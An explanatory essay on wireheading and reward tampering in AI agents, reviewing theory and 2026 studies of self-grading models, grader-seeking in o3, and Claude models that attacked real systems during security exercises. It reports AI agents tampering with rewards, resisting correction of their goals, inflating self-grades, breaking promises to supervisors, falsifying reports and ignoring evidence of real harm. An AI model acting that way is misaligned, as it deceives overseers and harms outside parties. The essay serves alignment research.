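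Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended the program to separate rewards from observations. According to their causal diagrams, an agent has a reason to fake its observations if it computes its reward from them, but gains nothing by doing so if the reward reaches it separately. In one of their mazes, a blue tile made every future observation look as if the agent were surrounded by reward dispensers, and the agent went to the tile. This supports the point about input-based utility. But in all four demonstrations they describe, the agent can increase its reward by tampering, so the claim that it would ignore tampering that gains it nothing rests on the diagrams.

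Aslanides also tested the knowledge-seeking agents. Orseau acknowledges that the 2011 version works properly only in a world without randomness. Otherwise it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which he says could count as self-delusion. It could choose the delusion box for the same reason. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that the agent prefers real observations if the box can't generate truly random ones and the agent can't already predict its environment.

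In Aslanides's maze, two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched a tile that produced random noise. A third agent, which valued an observation only for how much it taught the agent about its world, ignored the noise and explored normally. This corrected design comes from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013).

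In a maze where the dispenser was the only source of randomness, the two noise-seeking agents settled on it and, by accident, collected more reward than the agent designed to maximise reward. Aslanides couldn't explain why the reward maximiser did so badly. Someone who saw only where the agents ended up would probably have guessed that the noise-seekers were seeking reward.

### What the model takes for granted

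The most important idealisation is that the reward agent maximises reward by definition. Ring and Orseau wrote reward into its utility function rather than training it with rewards, and its use of the box follows from that utility function. *Math for AI safety* notes that systems trained with rewards often don't adopt reward as their goal. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions on histories, which can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

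Ring and Orseau acknowledge that their reasoning is informal. They call their results "statements" and "arguments", and Hibbard agrees that these aren't complete proofs. Ring and Orseau's agents also need unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser and Hibbard say that the main conclusion doesn't depend on this, and maze experiments by Majha and colleagues partly support their view. Agents with limited planning sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently took it.

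The model also assumes that the agent has explored enough to become as certain about the box as the argument requires. A real learner may never become that certain. Aslanides gave one agent a strong initial belief that the squares around it were traps, and it stayed in a corner for the whole run and never learned that they weren't. An agent that started with a similar belief that touching its own sensors was dangerous might never discover what it could do with them.

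Finally, the box uses no resources, never fails, and cannot be detected from the inner environment. If the greenhouse's owner found the tomatoes dead and the thermometer reading 20 degrees, they would probably switch the agent off. An agent that could foresee this might keep the tomatoes alive, but only as long as it needed the owner to leave it running.

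## Agents that judge outcomes by their model of the world

An agent whose utility comes from its thermometer reading can fake a reading of 20 degrees and keep its score even if the tomatoes freeze. In Hibbard's 2012 proposal, the agent instead infers the probable state of the world from everything it has observed and done, and then scores that state. Faking the reading doesn't raise its score, because the agent knows that a reading it wrote itself is no evidence about the tomatoes.

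### Caring about dogs that are out of sight

Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. As he writes, he can't see his dogs, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them he believes they are resting. He wants them to be happy and judges that they are, using a mental model of them that he built from earlier observations. Because he cares how they really are, he has a reason to avoid delusions about them. A recording of contented snoring would not comfort him if he knew it was a recording. Films on television also show him things that aren't happening, but he knows they are make-believe, so they don't change what he believes is happening in the kitchen.

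In the formal version, the agent chooses the model, q, that best explains its history, h, taking into account how probable each model was to begin with. The model has internal states that the agent may not observe directly. If z is one possible sequence of those states, the utility of the history is:

u(h) = the sum, over every possible z, of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Suppose utility is 1 if the greenhouse is warm and 0 if it isn't. With the heater on and a working thermometer, the agent might be 95% sure that the greenhouse is warm, for an expected utility of 0.95. If it fakes the thermometer reading, it might be only 80% sure, since it could no longer notice and fix a broken heater. Faking the reading therefore lowers its expected utility by 0.15.

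In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent watches what amounts to a switch, which keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores a point each time it correctly guesses the next position. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, an average of 0.875. With the delusion box on, it can't see the switch and averages 0.5. If it instead scored a point whenever its guess matched its observation, the box would be its best option, because it could write each guess into the next observation and average 1.

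This argument depends on the agent needing new information. Hibbard acknowledges that in a world without randomness, an agent that had learned an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself, so it would have no reason to use the box or to avoid it. He also says that two examples don't prove that every agent of this kind is safe from self-delusion.

Hibbard proves that an agent won't replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, provided that it judges each change by its current function, makes a change only for a definite gain, and runs a program that the environment can't read or alter. An agent with the goal "keep the greenhouse warm" wouldn't switch to "display 20 degrees", because the switch would lead to a colder greenhouse, which gets a low score under its current function.

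### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply similar reasoning to agents that receive rewards. They distinguish reward tampering from reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward's definition. A program playing a boat-racing game would be gaming its reward if it kept collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course, and tampering with it if it rewrote the score.

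An agent can tamper with its reward function, the rule that turns states of the world into rewards. Everitt and Hutter imagine a program that looks after a computer system and discovers a variable in memory that matches its reward. The program sets the variable to an enormous value, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it.

An agent can also give the rule false information without changing it. A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The delusion box is another example of this input tampering. When people's feedback trains the reward function, an agent may also tamper with that feedback.

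Everitt and Hutter use diagrams of cause and effect to find where an agent has a reason to tamper. The danger is a causal chain from the agent's action, through the reward function or its inputs, to the agent's reward. Locks and encryption might block the chain for a while, but a capable enough agent may get past them. Everitt and Hutter prefer to redesign what the agent maximises so that the chain no longer exists.

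### One diamond and five rocks

In the main example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid and earns reward according to what is in a goal area. Two squares on the grid control the reward function. One sets the value of a diamond, which starts at 1, and the other sets the value of a rock, which starts at −1. Stepping on either square flips the value it sets between 1 and −1. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks.

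Suppose the grid contains one diamond and five rocks, and only the final contents of the goal area count.

| Plan | Score by the function in force at the end | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the rock setting and deliver everything | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

A standard agent maximises the reward it will receive, so it flips the setting. Everitt and Hutter's alternative agent can consult the reward function without visiting a state to learn its reward. It simulates the result of each plan and scores that result with the current reward function. It gains nothing by flipping the setting, because its next action can't change the function it uses to choose that action.

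Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an experiment on a similar grid in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The standard agent collected more reward, but the agent that used its current reward function was much better at collecting diamonds, so judging the two by reward alone would have meant choosing the wrong one.

The designer still has to decide what the agent should assume about its own later behaviour. If the agent steps on the rock setting by accident, its next decision will use the altered function, and it will start collecting rocks. An agent that foresees this will avoid the square, because its later self would deliver everything, which would change the score under its present function from 1 to −4.

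Unfortunately, the same foresight also leads the agent to protect mistakes. If the designer had set rocks to 1 by accident, the agent would expect to score 6 by delivering everything, but only 1 if the designer corrected the setting. It would therefore have a reason to prevent the correction.

The agent can instead plan as though it will always use its current function, even if its settings change. It then has no reason to tamper with them or resist correction, but it may carelessly flip a setting. It may also take irreversible actions. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that can start an unstoppable process for making diamonds. The agent can predict that its user will want no more after the first million, but it starts the process anyway because its current function rewards every diamond.

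Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. That is right if the aim is to keep the agent's goal intact, but designers who suspect they got the goal wrong may prefer an agent that doesn't try to preserve it.

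Neither version prevents input tampering. In another of Everitt and Hutter's grids, the agent sees four squares at a time and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The unchanged reward function would give up to 4 points for a view full of fake diamonds. To remove this incentive, Everitt and Hutter adopt Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the grid instead of from what the camera shows. An agent can use both remedies together.

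### Learning what to value

Someone still has to write down which states of the world are good, which is easy for chess but very hard for a goal such as making people happy. In the value reinforcement learning that Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, the agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown true utility function instead of maximising them. It could then have an incentive to fake that evidence.

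Suppose a chess agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses deliberately and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, that report is consistent only with losing being worth 1. The agent thereby makes itself certain that losing is good, and it values the lost game at 1.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's actions. It may take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe have the same probabilities as the rewards implied by its current beliefs about what is valuable. Those beliefs give a lost game a 2/3 chance of a reward of −1 and a 1/3 chance of a reward of 1, so the agent can't lose and guarantee itself a 1. It then values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from rewards it hasn't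 arranged in advance. Similarly, looking in the fridge can tell you whether there is milk, but deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk.

They proved this for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and tested it in a world with 20 states. The agent also needs sensible initial beliefs, which in the test came from two states where the researchers knew the reward was undistorted.

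### Refusing the box and leaving it

In a 2013 note, Hibbard explains why he doesn't become addicted to methamphetamine. He expects the drug would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his wife, and he cares about both now. A person who refuses Nozick's machine can reason the same way. They may be sure they would be delighted in the tank and still stay out, because they judge the choice by what would happen to the things they care about today. The mother who chooses her son's recovery over comforting postcards also judges by her present concerns.

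An agent that judges outcomes by its model of the world may still choose to enter the experience machine. Pleasure is part of the world, so a hedonist who fully understood the machine would plug in for the pleasure. Everitt and Hutter describe the equivalent agent, whose utility function covers states of the world but counts only the reward that its sensors report, so it would fake the reward. An agent has a reason to refuse only if its utility depends on something besides its own inputs, such as the temperature of a greenhouse.

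Each agent's definition implies what it would do if it could enter the box, and what it would do if it learned that it had always been inside. The answers below assume that the agent believes what it learns and that the box reports the maximum reward.

| | Outside, with the chance to enter | Inside, with the chance to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Input-based agent | Enters | Stays |
| Model-based agent that values the greenhouse | Refuses | Leaves |
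| The same agent, if the box makes it value being inside | Refuses | Stays |
| People in surveys | Mostly refuse | About half stay |

The input-based agent stays because leaving can't raise its reward and will probably lower it. The model-based agent discovers that its readings never came from the greenhouse. It leaves because the real tomatoes may be freezing and it can look after them better if it can see them. If there were no greenhouse outside, it would have no reason to leave. Each agent compares the same two futures wherever it starts, so neither favours its current situation just because it is already there. These conclusions follow from the definitions of the two agents, and a trained agent may fit neither definition.

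The result changes if the box alters the agent's values. An agent that foresees the alteration refuses to enter because it judges by its original values, but once inside it judges by the altered ones and stays. People also refuse to enter but choose to stay, yet the agent's choices don't show status quo bias, because it chose what it valued most both times. People who had come to care about the machine's characters could likewise stay because their values had changed. However, their wish to stay would be poor evidence that entering had been good for them, because the machine would have produced that wish.

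Some alterations would not keep an agent inside the experience machine. The 2016 paper on self-modification describes a chess program that can use a bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the program then judged the future by that function, every outcome would score 1, including one in which somebody restored the original. An agent altered this way would have no reason to prefer staying in the machine to leaving it.

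### When the model or the goal is wrong

A model-based agent can fail badly if its model is inaccurate. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He argues that agents with inaccurate models would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. That is true of very bad models, but an agent could tell a pistol from a hair dryer and still be wrong about its own sensors.

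Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built an agent that judges changes to itself by its present values. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent briefly trains two copies of itself, one with that experience and one without. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores that behaviour using its own current estimates of what is rewarding. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

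One test used a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. The standard learner exploited the switch, while the new system continued to prefer diamonds. Across seven tasks, the new system did about as well as an agent that learned from the true reward.

In one task, which is close to the delusion box, the agent waters tomatoes, and a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The agent ignored the bucket only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that the illusion didn't affect. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they physically are. In all the main experiments the agent predicted behaviour using the environment's true dynamics, and the researchers tried a learned model in only one simple task. The experiments are therefore good evidence that judging by present values works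 when the agent's model is accurate, but little evidence that an agent can learn an accurate model while something distorts what it sees.

The agent's values can also come from bad data. Opryshko and colleagues' system needs some initial experience that contains no reward hacking. In one task, 300 steps of practice in a safe version of the task were enough for every run to succeed, but without practice the system did no better than the standard learner. If its initial estimates favour the wrong behaviour, it will keep that behaviour. For example, if it had learned from the start that bonus items were valuable, it wouldn't stop the boat from circling for them.

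Everitt and Hutter give an example of bad feedback. An agent can ask an expert, who truthfully says that the user wants diamonds, or a fool, who always says rocks. Rocks are easy to collect, but each attempt to find a diamond succeeds only a quarter of the time. In an episode with two actions, a standard agent expects a reward of 0.5 from looking for diamonds and 1 from consulting the fool and then collecting a rock. An agent that has already heard from the expert, and judges both plans by that advice, gives the fool's plan a score of 0. But if it had heard from the fool first, the same rule would have committed it to collecting rocks.

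Even with good data, it is hard to make a learned system's goal refer to the right things. Hibbard considers a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designer has to write this function before the agent has learned anything about the world, and the agent must later find something in its model that matches "John Smith" and "healthy". It may find nothing, or the wrong thing. If an agent's goal mentioned tomatoes and it had always lived in a detailed simulation, it might match "tomatoes" to simulated plants, and would then have a reason to stay in the simulation and water them.

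If the model is a neural network, its designer may not know how it represents anything. Everitt and Hutter imagine a model that uses the numbers 0.9 and 0.1 to represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. After retraining, the same belief might appear as 0.1 and 0.9. A reward function that takes those numbers as input would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent could also gain reward by getting into belief states that the reward function interprets incorrectly.

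They add that a model trained to predict observations will represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal it. If no later observation could distinguish living tomatoes from a perfect illusion of them, that training would not make the model represent the difference.

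## Whether trained AI models pursue reward or the intended result

The agents in the last two sections maximise a utility function that somebody wrote for them, but developers don't write one for a large language model, which learns to produce text from a vast amount of human writing. They train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, another model or a set of automatic tests) scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers can't tell from a high score whether the model has come to pursue the score itself or the result that the score was supposed to measure.

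### Two accounts of what reward does

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable enough agent would pursue the reward itself. It compares such an agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once the cub grows into a grizzly that can take the fish out of the trainer's hands, it no longer has any reason to perform.

Textbook reinforcement learning puts the reward mechanism outside the agent's world, where the agent can't change it. But a real system's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and the computer is part of the world. A system that understood this could notice that every success in training, whatever the task, ended with a high value in the same memory location. If it could write to that location, it could give itself the maximum reward at every step, even on tasks it couldn't do.

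Bengio and colleagues think a system that has never tampered with its reward could work out from its knowledge of computers that tampering would increase it. They call this the correct way for the system to generalise from its training. They draw on *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which considers an agent that receives a large reward whenever we are satisfied with the world and must discover what satisfies us. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfies us, and "no observation can refute that". Such an agent would also have a reason to behave well until it could tamper safely, since people would switch it off if they caught it tampering.

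The AI researcher Alex Turner had already argued the opposite in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that thinking is mostly about something other than reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. It is presumably thinking about rubbish and bins as it does this, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later it learns that a button controls its reward. Pressing the button would train it to press the button more, and less rubbish would then reach the bin, which makes pressing it a bad plan by the robot's current standards. Everitt and Hutter's agent leaves the rock setting alone for the same reason, but they designed it to reason that way, whereas Turner expects ordinary training to have this effect.

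In reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a certain goal, and that goal is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but that didn't become their overriding aim.

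Training will not necessarily find the policy that earns the most reward. Some learning algorithms provably do, given enough exploration. Turner points out that such an algorithm would make you cross the world for cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. But a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so real learners never try most actions.

The weak point in Bengio and colleagues' argument is that it describes what a "smart reward-motivated agent" would conclude, while Turner questions whether training produces an agent with that motive. No observation can refute the idea that reward itself was the goal, but this doesn't help their argument, because as long as the robot never tampers during training, no observation can refute the idea that the goal was a clean floor either.

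Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for robots that collect rubbish. A language model is trained on many kinds of tasks, all of them graded. Turner acknowledges that such broad training could strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, while habits specific to one task are strengthened only in that task's setting. He also says he had not analysed systems that start out as language models. Such a system has been trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so it already has thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He limits his claim to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without having it plan ahead using a model of the world.

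### What human refusals can show

Turner thinks his account explains why people usually don't wirehead. People come to care about things such as their dogs through something like reinforcement learning, and they don't want to become someone who cares only about a stimulated brain. The essayist Brian Tomasik suggests that intelligent agents may decline to fool themselves because doing so would fail by the standards of their present beliefs and values, though he calls the argument speculative.

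In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky turns down pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery. He also says he wouldn't enter a convincing simulation, even if he could take a pill to forget that he was in one. He values a scientific discovery only if somebody really makes it and somebody enjoys it. He concludes that his values don't reduce to anyone's mental states, but he draws no conclusion about machines.

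Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a person who wants an apricot on a plate and presses a button to reward an AI agent when they see one there. The agent can get the reward by supplying an apricot, making a cheap fake that fools the person, or taking control of the button. If training has made the agent pursue the reward signal, it has no reason to prefer the real apricot.

If people learn partly from reward and still come to care about their dogs, Turner has an existence proof that learning from reward doesn't have to produce a creature that cares only about reward. The human case is much less useful for predicting what a trained AI model will care about. Turner says that he doesn't know how pleasure is related to the brain's learning signals, so someone who turns down a lifetime of pleasure hasn't necessarily turned down reward in his sense. Evolution has also had a long time to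 weed out people who would rather stimulate themselves than eat, and language models have no such evolutionary history. Children also love their parents years before they hear that brains have reward circuits, whereas a language model reads about reward first.

Human behaviour also gives some support to Bengio and colleagues. Tomasik points out that people take drugs that mimic natural pleasure signals, and Turner concedes that some people value reward strongly and many value it weakly. Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, which is a small-scale version of choosing the experience machine. In Weijers's survey, a third of the students accepted a lifelong experience machine.

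Most adults know that heroin is intensely pleasurable and never try it. Knowing that a shortcut exists doesn't reliably make people take it, whereas in the analogy this knowledge alone changes the bear's behaviour. The analogy is also imperfect because the fish the bear takes are real. Its disobedience to its trainer is alarming, but it hasn't lost interest in the world. A bear that resembled the people who choose Nozick's experience machine would prefer an electrode that produced the taste of fish.

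### Cheating, pleasing and pretending

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that sorts dates, and five automatic tests determine the model's score. The model could earn full marks through three kinds of behaviour that do not come from a wish to help the user.

- The model exploits a flawed test. It writes a program that contains the five expected answers and can't sort anything else. It may do this out of habit, without considering the grader at all.
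- The model wants the grader's approval. It writes whatever it believes the grader will score highly, and would write something else if it came to believe that the grader's tastes had changed. When the grader is a good one, the user gets a perfectly good program.
- The model prefers false inputs to real success. It could write a working program, but it would rather produce a false report that all five tests passed.

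Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. A model that wants approval could meet this definition without wanting to deceive itself. Nozick's deceived artist wanted people to admire the work, which gives such an artist a reason to stay out of the experience machine. Likewise, a model that cares what the grader really thinks has no reason to seek an imaginary good mark. Only a model that prefers false inputs closely resembles a person who chooses the experience machine.

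The comparison with the experience machine is looser still because a language model doesn't usually see its reward during training. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change the model. Overwriting that number would only change how the model behaved afterwards, and would give it nothing like the pleasure a person would feel in the machine's tank.

### Models that mark their own work

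In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) let two fairly small language models set their own reward. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news story in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself but earned reward only for accuracy. In the control condition, it gave no grade and earned reward for accuracy.

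When a model grades its own work and the grade is its reward, giving itself full marks is always the policy that earns the most reward. If full marks are worth 1 and an honest attempt earns at most r, where r is less than 1, then full marks earn at least 1 − r more. Choosing them doesn't reduce later rewards, because the model can give itself full marks next time too.

Training produced this policy. On the summaries, the reward of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

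Control over the reward accounts for only part of the inflation. On the summaries, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, which leaves about 0.37 attributable to the reward. Some of the 0.55 may come from the accuracy measure rather than overconfidence. Africa and Ting measured accuracy by how closely a summary's wording matched a reference summary, so a good summary in different words would get a low score. On the film reviews, where the right answer was clearer, self-grades that set the reward were only about 0.20 too high.

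The study measures how much models exploit a flawed test. It doesn't show that the models wanted high grades, because training could have strengthened a habit of writing a high number, much as Turner would predict. Researchers could test this by convincing a trained model that low grades now earn the reward. If the model wanted reward, it would switch to low grades at once, but if it only had the habit, it would keep giving itself full marks.

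Success earned the models no reward in that condition, so they did not give up real success for a false report of it either. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades and still got about 75% of its sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But correct sums brought no reward, so the training seems more likely to have left the model's existing arithmetic ability unchanged.

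### A satisfaction button

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents a reward for real success and a way to tamper. In one puzzle, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three simulated needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5. The agent's discomfort was the sum of the squares of these needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent received a reward when discomfort fell and a penalty when it rose. Some agents also had a button that reset all three needs to zero.

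The first press of the button at the start of an episode gives a reward of 0.75, and a second press straight afterwards gives nothing. Waiting for the needs to build up again doesn't help, because the growing discomfort subtracts as much reward as the next press adds. An agent that never solves the puzzle can therefore earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts at the settings used for training and found that an agent could earn at least 1.46 on all of them by pressing the button once or twice and solving the puzzle.

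With a button that let them fill their own satisfaction signal, agents solved the puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the button. In a second puzzle, they solved 0 of 20 with the button and 20 of 20 without it. Agents with the signal and the button also did worse than agents with no satisfaction signal. In one setting, agents that received only the puzzle's own reward solved it in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with the signal and the button solved it in 1.

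The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so these figures don't reflect a learned preference for the button's false satisfaction over the goal. An agent choosing at random among the seven available actions would press the button about once every seven steps. The agents had failed to learn a policy that would have brought them more reward, and a penalty of 0.1 for each press was enough for them to solve the puzzle in every run.

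Metoyer calls the result wireheading, and pressing the button does tamper with an input to the reward function. But the study measures whether an easy way to tamper can stop an agent from learning its task, not whether the agent wants approval or prefers false inputs to real success. Designers should worry about this failure to learn regardless of what the agent wants.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

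A model that tries to satisfy its users and one that tries to satisfy its grader behave the same whenever the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, changed what models believed about the grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

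Simply telling a model what the grader likes works badly, because a capable model may recognise the test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on invented news articles, memos and academic papers, about 4,600 documents for each belief. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote some Python, and the researchers calculated:

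gap = how often the model uses comprehensions when the grader likes them and users don't − how often it uses them when users like them and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences must conflict for the gap to show this. A model that learned only about the grader's preference might use comprehensions because it inferred that users would like them too, or because, as OpenAI notes in its account of the study, the documents had made comprehensions more salient.

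The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of the four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had also leaned towards the grader, and training moved it towards users. A change in a model's leaning is therefore probably more informative than the leaning's absolute size.

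They then tested four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other three. The trend was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some longer ones.

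In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught the model | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

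The late model broke its promise about as often before it had seen the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, so it was probably assuming this already. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its word 91% of the time, even though it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The gap was also much larger late in training on a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

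Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. Changing the grader's supposed preference between loops and comprehensions shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the unmodified version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points. This suggests that a model can learn to exploit tests and still respond fairly little to the grader's supposed preferences, although Kimi may have absorbed the documents less well.

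The study measures whether models seek the grader's approval, and it is the best evidence here that training can produce this tendency. It counts against the hope that reward strengthens only task-specific habits. It doesn't confirm Bengio and colleagues' prediction, though, because the model that broke its promise was trying to finish a real task, not to overwrite its score. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. Knowing that reward produced the behaviour doesn't settle this, because the cause of a desire can differ from its aim.

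A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence of its motives. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 models mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their runs but aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also describe work on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training.

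### Models that were told they were in a simulation

An agent can do harm because of what it wants or because of what it believes. Someone who crashes a real plane while believing it is a flight simulator may still care about passengers.

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude AI models attacked real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but this was untrue because of a misunderstanding with a partner. In its first account, Anthropic wrote that the models were acting under a "false belief". If that were the whole explanation, the incidents would provide little evidence about the models' goals.

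In September, Anthropic published an assessment that makes the false belief a much weaker explanation. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, but it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and Anthropic judged its actions consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked.

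Like Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic changed what a model had reason to believe and checked whether its behaviour changed too. The model may still have thought a simulation was more likely, but that would not be much of an excuse for carrying on. Suppose, for illustration, that completing the exercise is worth 1 unit and attacking a real company does 50 units of harm. If p is the probability that the company is real, the expected value of carrying on is 1 − 50p, which is negative when p is above 2%. A model that weighed the harm properly would therefore stop unless it was at least 98% sure it was in a simulation.

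The technology site TechSpot reports that two other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was probably real, while an internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target had nothing to do with the exercise. According to TechSpot, Anthropic identified problems with recklessness and with motivated reasoning, which is when a model explains away evidence against its beliefs. Motivated reasoning makes belief and preference harder to separate, because a model's preference for finishing an exercise can lead it to keep believing that nobody will get hurt.

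The incidents don't show that any of the models preferred simulated success to real success. Anthropic found that all their actions were aimed at solving the exercises, and a model that would accept a false success would not have needed to enter anyone's system. The models that carried on may have been pursuing a solution or a good score, and the incidents don't show which.
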